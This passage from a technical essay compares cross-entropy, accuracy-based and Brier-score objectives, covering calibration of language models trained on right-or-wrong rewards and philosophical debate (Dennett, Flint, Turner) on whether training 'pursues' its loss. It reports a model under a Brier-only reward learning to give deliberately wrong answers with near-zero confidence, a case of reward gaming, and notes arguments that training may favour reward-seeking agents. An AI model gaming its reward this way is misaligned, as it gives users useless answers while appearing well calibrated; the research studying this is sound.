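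Karpukhin and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the logits and maximise the chance that the correct class still has the highest logit. With two classes, a margin of 2 and noise of standard deviation 1 on each logit, that chance is 92%. Doubling the logits or halving the noise raises it to 99.8%. Only the ratio of logits to noise matters, so this objective also rewards unlimited confidence.

They found this out in practice. When the network could choose its own noise level, training quickly reduced it and got stuck, usually in a poor solution. They therefore normalised the logits and lowered the noise on a fixed schedule, from 10 to 1 for neural networks, which takes the overall level of confidence largely out of the optimiser's hands. These are some of the resulting test accuracies, with linear models in the first two rows and neural networks trained by ordinary gradient descent with momentum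 in the others:

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Hinge loss | EXACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car evaluation | 91.9% | 92.8% | 95.2% |
| Cylinder bands (printing faults) | 72.8% | 74.4% | 77.2% |
| SVHN | 97.6% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 94.4% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.2% | 79.4% | 80.7% |

The linear models show most clearly how training on cross-entropy can lower accuracy, because they are too simple to fit every example and can get some right only by getting others wrong. On the cylinder data, EXACT raised training accuracy from 80.3% to 87.4%. But the table includes the two tabular datasets with the largest gains, and on several of the other eight the methods tied or EXACT did slightly worse.

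In the image experiments, EXACT was best in seven of the twelve combinations of dataset and optimiser and cross-entropy in two. The hinge loss was best in the other three, all on handwritten digits. With Adam, EXACT reached 93.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.3% for cross-entropy, and the hinge loss reached 58.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 71.3% for cross-entropy. Optimising something closer to accuracy can improve accuracy, but the gains in large networks are about a percentage point or less and depend on the optimiser.

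### Language models rewarded for right answers

Developers often train language models on questions with checkable answers by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is expected-accuracy training by another route. The model samples an answer $a$ with probability $p_a$, and the simplest method, REINFORCE, multiplies the reward $c_a$ by the gradient of $\log p_a$. The average update is

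$$\sum_a p_a\, c_a\, \nabla \log p_a = \sum_a c_a \nabla p_a$$

which is the gradient of the probability of being right. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that the same method can estimate the gradient of their own objective.

Both features of expected accuracy carry over to training with right-or-wrong rewards. If the model finds the right answer to a question once in 1,000 attempts, that question contributes almost nothing to the average update, whereas cross-entropy training on a written-out correct answer would produce a large update. And if an answer is right 70% of the time, the average reward is highest when the model always gives that answer. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that right-or-wrong rewards will cause overconfidence, because they make accuracy the objective instead of a proper scoring rule. Nakkiran and colleagues saw a loss of calibration after reinforcement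 learning, which fits this prediction.

A small change to the reward removes the preference for certainty. *Narrow Decision Models* describes a reward of $c_a - p_a$, which subtracts the model's own probability for the answer it sampled. If each update treats the reward as a fixed number, the average update becomes

$$\sum_a (c_a - p_a)\nabla p_a = -\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla \sum_a (c_a - p_a)^2$$

This lowers the Brier score (also called Brier loss), which is strictly proper. For the cat photographs, the update is proportional to $0.7 - q$, so it is zero when $q$ equals the true frequency. The overconfidence therefore comes from the reward, not from learning by trial and error. Training by reward is still useful when the developer learns only whether the chosen answer was right. For example, after sending a message to one department, the developer may learn that the department was wrong but not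 which one was right.

### Adding a scoring rule to the reward

Language models can also state their confidence in words, and right-or-wrong rewards affect this stated confidence differently from the probabilities behind the answer. If the reward depends only on the answer, a model gets the same reward whether it says it is 50% or 100% sure, so the reward neither inflates the stated number nor keeps it accurate. It also favours guessing, since an answer with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" gets nothing.

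*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025) adds a scoring rule for the stated confidence $q$. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. One might worry that the model would give deliberately wrong answers in order to state its confidence perfectly. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the best report is $q = p$, and the expected reward is then

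$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This always rises with $p$, so a better answer always pays.

Cross-entropy would be a poor choice for the added term. With a logarithmic penalty of the same weight, an honest confidence report on an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model would earn more by answering wrongly whenever its chance of being right was below about 65%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this problem as the reason for choosing the Brier score and says the Brier score avoids it because it is bounded. But even a bounded penalty can cause this problem if its weight is too large. If the Brier penalty counted double, the expected reward would be $p(2p - 1)$, which is negative for any answer that is more likely wrong than right.

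*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several such rewards on Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion weights, using modified questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. The last column gives the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

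| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Ranking of right above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 62.7% | 0.365 | 0.51 |
| Right answer minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 0.042 | 0.64 |
| "Brier-2" | 53.0% | 0.016 | 0.77 |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.005 | – |

With the right-or-wrong reward, the model's stated confidence averaged about 99%, but only 63% of its answers were right. Its confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. On a harder group of questions, only 42.5% of its answers were right, but its confidence still averaged about 97%. Adding the Brier penalty cut the calibration error by almost 90% without reducing accuracy. These figures come from one small model and one dataset.

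In the last row, the reward ignored accuracy, and the model learned to give wrong answers with almost no confidence. This made its calibration nearly perfect but its answers useless. The Brier-2 reward improved calibration but lowered accuracy by ten points, and on the harder questions its accuracy was 23.2%, compared with 42.5% for the right-or-wrong reward. If Brier-2 doubles the penalty, as its name suggests, these losses are expected, because a deliberately wrong answer would have earned more than an honest attempt on any question the model was more likely to get wrong than right.

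## Whether training pursues cross-entropy, accuracy or neither

Networks trained on cross-entropy go on changing after they have stopped making mistakes on their training set. One could conclude that training was after low cross-entropy all along. In steps, the argument is:

1. A process pursues whatever its changes consistently track.
2. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, further training can't raise its training accuracy, but it still changes the weights.
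3. Those changes lower the cross-entropy on the training set.
4. So training pursues cross-entropy and not accuracy.

The second and third premises are mostly true. Large steps can raise the loss for a while, and weight decay can stop the growth. But in Soudry and colleagues' long CIFAR-10 run, training error was 0% at epoch 2,000, and the loss still fell by about two thirds over the next 2,000 epochs.

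The first premise, that training pursues whatever it tracks late in a run, is much weaker. Late training also tracks the length of the weight vector and the total electricity used. In a ResNet from Guo and colleagues' 2017 paper, cross-entropy on new images also rose late in training, yet nobody would say that training pursued a worse test loss. Training would have to keep tracking a quantity under other conditions for that quantity to count as pursued, and a single run can't show that.

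Even with a better first premise, it wouldn't follow that training doesn't pursue accuracy. When accuracy is stuck at 100%, any further change shows only how training chooses between solutions that are equally accurate. Cases where cross-entropy and accuracy conflict are better evidence. On the cylinder-printing data of Karpukhin and colleagues, linear classifiers trained on cross-entropy got fewer training examples right than those trained on an objective closer to accuracy. This is stronger evidence against accuracy as the aim of the gradient steps than any amount of logit growth.

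### What pursuit requires

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we work from its material and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume it will do what its maker designed it to do, as we do with alarm clocks. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett argues that if the intentional stance lets us predict a thing's behavior reliably and in detail, the thing really does have beliefs and desires.

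He anticipates the objection that this would count everything as having beliefs and desires. We could say that a lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there, which correctly predicts that it won't move. He excludes the lectern because this description doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict.

Taking the intentional stance towards a training run, by treating it as an agent that wants low training loss, correctly predicts that logits will grow on separable data but badly overestimates how fast. On the four support vectors used earlier, doubling the weights at step 1,000 would immediately cut the loss a thousandfold, so a rational agent that wanted low loss would do it. Gradient descent doesn't reach that loss until step 1,000,000. The logit gradient $p_k - t_k$ predicts both the direction and the speed, so the intentional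 stance adds nothing for four points. For a network with millions of weights, nobody can work through the arithmetic in advance, so it is useful to forecast that training will probably find any easy route to a lower training loss.

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) gives a less demanding definition that doesn't mention minds. An optimising system tends to move from a wide range of starting points (its basin) towards a much smaller set of target states, and still does so after a disturbance. Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its estimate while it is running, the next steps correct the error. A negative estimate would be outside the basin, however, because the objective has a second minimum at minus the root and the program would move there instead. Billiard balls don't meet the definition, because moving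 one ball changes where they all come to rest.

Flint also asks whether a tiny change could give the system a different target. Changing a few memory cells can redirect a robot, but no tiny change will make a ball in a valley roll somewhere else. Training is like the robot, since editing one line of code replaces the loss. Flint classes a finished network that recognises faces as an AI system but not an optimising system. So in his sense, training can pursue a target even if the classifier it produces does not.

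### Cross-entropy or accuracy

The first answer to the argument keeps its conclusion, that training pursues the surrogate (cross-entropy), but supports it with better grounds. Each update is computed from the gradient of the training loss, without using accuracy, so when the two conflict, training follows the loss. If Flint's system is taken to be the computer and its training code, its target is the set of weights with low training loss. Someone who knows this can predict what training will do with untried data and labels.

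Training pursues cross-entropy only in the sense of the average loss over the recorded training labels, plus any penalty on the weights. Temperature scaling showed that shrinking the logits would have lowered the loss on new images, but training had enlarged them.

A second answer treats the people developing the classifier as part of the system. Flint's example is a team building a house in a sealed chamber. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back. Teams that develop classifiers similarly restore lost accuracy. When Prieto and colleagues replaced softmax with StableMax on ImageNet, accuracy fell by more than three points, and a team that wanted an accurate ImageNet classifier would switch back to softmax. Kornblith and colleagues tuned each of their nine losses for held-out accuracy, and all nine reached accuracies within a percentage point of one another, though the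 learned features differed enormously. Selecting for accuracy would produce that pattern, although the shared architecture and data would also tend to make the accuracies similar.

The second answer also explains why overconfidence could go uncorrected. A team that checks only accuracy has no reason to adjust confidence, so the loss and the optimiser determine it. Dennett's design stance lets us predict that a classifier will classify well, but it doesn't help us predict side effects that nobody designed.

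I don't think these two answers compete, since each describes a different system. Flint notes that people need a liver to earn money, but that it would be a mistake to single out the liver as the part of a person that earns it. Gradient descent on cross-entropy is likewise one component of a larger process aimed at accuracy. Unlike the liver in Flint's example, though, a training run also meets his definition by itself.

 

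### Loss, optimiser and architecture together

Different networks can reach low training loss. For example, Adam and plain gradient descent approach different classifiers on separable data. A third answer is therefore that the loss, the optimiser and the architecture together determine which network a run produces, and that calling any one of them the aim is arbitrary.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows the same thing across nine optimisers. The task was to recover a hidden 40 × 40 matrix from too few measurements to determine it. The matrix had rank 3, meaning its rows are all combinations of three patterns. The model was a product of two matrices trained on squared error, and infinitely many solutions fit the data perfectly. Every optimiser brought the training loss below $10^{-7}$, but they recovered different matrices. With each at its best learning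 rate, gradient descent and three others had errors of at most 0.313 relative to the size of the hidden matrix. Adam and the other four had errors of at least 0.337, and Adam's averaged 0.57.

The two groups respond differently to a rotation of the model's internal coordinates. Rotating both factors together leaves their product, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4). Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, so it goes along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that this gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam steps along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. Gradient descent steps along (0.6, 0.8) either way. When Singh gave Adam a single step size shared by all the weights, its average error fell from 0.57 to 0.20.

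The effect also appeared in transformers. Two copies of a transformer that differed only by such a rotation started as exactly the same function, but they diverged from each other at Adam's first step. By the end of training, the products of weights that determine their attention scores differed by 56%.

The sorting isn't perfect. Muon left its group at the highest learning rates that still fitted the data, and two other optimisers broke the pattern on larger matrices. But the experiment still shows that it is hard to predict from the loss alone which solution a run will reach. The prediction also requires the optimiser's geometry, which the loss doesn't include. This threatens the first answer less than it may seem to, because all nine optimisers reached a very low loss, and the loss accounts for that shared result.

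### Updates without an aim

A fourth answer is that training pursues nothing. On this view, the loss gives each update its direction, the updates change the weights, and that is a complete account. An argument in Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* can be used to support this. Bennett allows that an intentional explanation, one that cites an aim, can be worth having even when each episode it covers has a deeper explanation of its own, because it groups the episodes together. But one formula already covers every step of gradient descent, so citing an aim would do little more to group the steps.

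In *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on reinforcement learning, Turner (2022) argues that trained agents generally won't come to value reward for its own sake. He also argues that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, rather than expressing how good an outcome is, and that loss signals likewise just provide updates.

The first claim is about what trained agents value, not what training pursues. Turner asks whether an agent would reliably choose reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. An image classifier never makes such a choice. Turner's argument from evolution is also about what a process produces. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness but didn't produce animals that aim at it. An agent's aims therefore can't be inferred just from the process that produced it, though this leaves open how to describe that process. Paul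 Christiano's reply is also about trained agents. He argued that a capable system that chooses actions because it expects reward will tend to outperform one that just tries to complete the task, so gradient descent should come to favour it.

Turner's second claim does bear on training. In *Four usages of "loss" in AI* (2022), he distinguishes four uses of the word: the loss a computer physically calculates, the mathematical function behind it, the loss as a representation of a goal, and the loss as something agents want to minimise. He would keep the first two and drop the third. His essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* argues that a loss function doesn't have to reflect what its designers want, because its job is to shape the network. On this view, cross-entropy is a calculation that changes weights, and saying that training pursues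 it adds nothing.

I think the most useful reply to Turner came from Chris van Merwijk, a co-author of a paper on trained networks that themselves optimise. He said that describing a training algorithm as "trying" to achieve an objective had only ever been a metaphor. If two people agree that reward acts only by reinforcing computations, but one of them still calls it an objective, van Merwijk couldn't see what fact about the mechanism they disagreed on. Turner answered that the word still misleads people. Much of the fourth answer, as it applies to the training process, is therefore a recommendation about which words to use.

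The vocabulary can still matter if it helps with prediction. In the replies to *Four usages of "loss" in AI*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center argued that gradient descent, given enough time, corrects behaviour that gets a high loss, so it makes sense to ask which bad behaviours would get a low one. He also suggested predicting GPT-3, a 2020 language model, by asking what the best next-word prediction would be, given what the model knows and how well it can reason. He thought this would do very well in a contest of short pieces of advice for predicting GPT-3, though he called it far from perfect and allowed that another method might do a lot better. This was a judgement from experience, not a measured result, but it is the kind of success that Dennett asks for. He also thought it plausible that training could produce a system that reasons about how to get a low loss, or one that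 nobody could describe as pursuing goals at all.

### Probabilities as the original aim

A fifth answer is that the supposed surplus is the main purpose of training. The argument from surplus pressures rests on the assumption that people wanted classification accuracy. But someone who wants to know how likely a photograph is to show a cat needs accurate probabilities, which cross-entropy can reward and classification accuracy does not measure. On this view, classification accuracy is a crude substitute, popular because right answers are easy to count.

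The fifth answer explains well why the formula has the shape it does and what some people use it for. It is less good at explaining late training on a small dataset, where each image has one recorded label and the loss rewards certainty about that label. It fits better where data are so plentiful that training rarely repeats an example. For someone who wants true probabilities, the training loss is a surrogate for the loss on new data, and sometimes not the best one. On CIFAR-100, Komisarenko and Kull got lower test cross-entropy by training on focal loss and then rescaling.

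### Swapping the loss

One test is to change the loss and see whether the outcome changes with it. It usually does, as label smoothing showed. This favours the claim that training pursues whichever loss people give it, which is more modest than the argument's conclusion.

The best-known effect of cross-entropy training beyond accuracy, the unlimited growth of logits, also occurs when training on expected accuracy. Swapping one objective for the other would be informative mainly on examples that the network gets badly wrong.

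Even when the loss stays fixed, the outcome also depends on the optimiser and the stopping criterion. With the ⊥Grad optimiser, networks learned modular addition, which they had otherwise learned late or never. Among the checkpoints that Soudry and colleagues reported, validation loss was lowest at epoch 50 and validation error was lowest at epoch 4,000. The last-layer weights at those two checkpoints differ in length by a factor of two. The test therefore supports each of the first three answers for a different part of the process.

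### Shrinking the logits in mid-training

Flint's example of the overwritten variable suggests a second test, which is to halve the logits partway through training and see whether they grow back. Halving them leaves every predicted class unchanged, so a process that responded only to accuracy would not correct the change.

For the four support vectors, the result follows from the update rule. Each step raises the margin $u$ by $1/(1+e^u)$, which depends only on the current margin. At step 1,000,000 the margin is 13.8. Halving the weights reduces it to 6.9, its value at step 1,000. Training then repeats the same steps, and the logits recover after about another 999,000.

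Doubling the weights, by contrast, raises the margin to 27.6, and further training doesn't bring it back down, because a larger margin always means a lower loss. Flint's example of gradient descent assumes a convex objective with a minimum to reach, but the loss here has no minimum. He also allows targets without an upper limit, such as a person's bank balance, so the case still fits his definition if we take the target to be any loss below some small threshold. With label smoothing or weight decay, the margin would return to a finite value whether it had been pushed above or below that value. Under weight decay, that value minimises the loss plus the penalty, so the test still wouldn't show that training pursues cross-entropy alone.

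A deep network wouldn't simply repeat its earlier training after its final layer's weights and biases were halved. The halving leaves the features unchanged but makes the logit gradients much larger, so further training could change the features as well as the scale. Adam would complicate the test further because its running averages of squared gradients would still reflect the tiny gradients from before the change. For a few dozen steps, it would move the weights several times as far as usual. An experimenter would need to run the test with and without resetting those averages.

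If the logits grew back after being reduced, that would rule out chance drift as the explanation for their earlier growth. It wouldn't show whether training pursues a loss or only follows its gradient, since we would expect regrowth in either case.

### Other objectives with the same path

The last test asks whether some other objective would predict the same changes. Many would. Let $L$ be the total training loss and let $\varphi$ be any function whose slope is always positive, so that $\varphi(L)$ rises and falls with $L$. By the chain rule,

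$$\nabla \varphi(L) = \varphi'(L)\,\nabla L$$

The two gradients point the same way at every setting of the weights and differ only in length. Now consider gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. On $\varphi(L)$, the weights $\theta$ follow

$$\frac{d\theta}{ds} = -\varphi'(L)\,\nabla L$$

If we measure time with a new clock that runs at the rate $dt = \varphi'(L)\,ds$, this becomes

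$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L$$

which is gradient flow on $L$ itself. The weights pass through the same points in the same order, at a different speed. Singh proves the general version for any positive factor on the gradient, and notes that the whole path carries over if the new clock runs to infinity. Conclusions about the path or its limit then transfer, and conclusions about rates don't. *Optimization by Reparametrization* (2026) uses the same change of clock for mirror flow, a generalisation of gradient flow in which the geometry varies from place to place.

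The speeds can differ enormously. The table shows how long the four support vectors take to reach two margins under three objectives, with $L$ as the average loss and one unit of time matching one ordinary training step:

| Objective | Time to reach a margin of 6.9 | Time to reach a margin of 13.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $L$ | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| $L^2$ | 250,000 | 250 billion |
| $\log L$ | 7.3 | 14.3 |

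The weights move along the same straight line in all three rows, so you can't tell from the line alone which objective produced it. Timing wouldn't help much either, because changing the step size during training can turn one row into another.

The function has to act on the total. Suppose two examples have losses of 2 and 0.1 and gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$. Squaring the sum of the losses gives a gradient of $4.2\,g_1 + 4.2\,g_2$, which has the original direction. Squaring each loss first gives $4\,g_1 + 0.2\,g_2$, which mostly follows the first example. Focal loss and expected accuracy change the examples' relative weights in this way, so they usually lead to a different path. Training in small batches has a similar effect if the function acts on each batch's loss separately. (The four support vectors can't reveal even these differences, because their margins are always equal.)

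Dennett accepts that two interpretations can fit the same behaviour about equally well, and he regards it as an objective fact when they do. In his thermostat example, the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so we can learn little from its states about what it "wants". The problem is milder for cross-entropy. $L$, $L^2$ and $\log L$ rank all settings of the weights in the same order, so someone who thinks training pursues cross-entropy can say that it pursues this ranking, without specifying a scale.

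The choice of scale, $L$ or $\log L$, would matter to an agent that had to take risks. Such an agent might have to choose between a certain loss of 0.1 and a coin toss between losses of 0.001 and 0.3. An agent that minimised expected $L$ would take the certain loss, because the coin toss has an average loss of 0.15. An agent that minimised expected $\log L$ would take the coin toss, because its average logarithm is −4.1, compared with −2.3 for the certain loss. The agent's choice would therefore show which objective it had. Gradient descent takes the step that the gradient specifies, without weighing gambles like this, so its behaviour gives no reason to attribute one of these objectives to it over the other.
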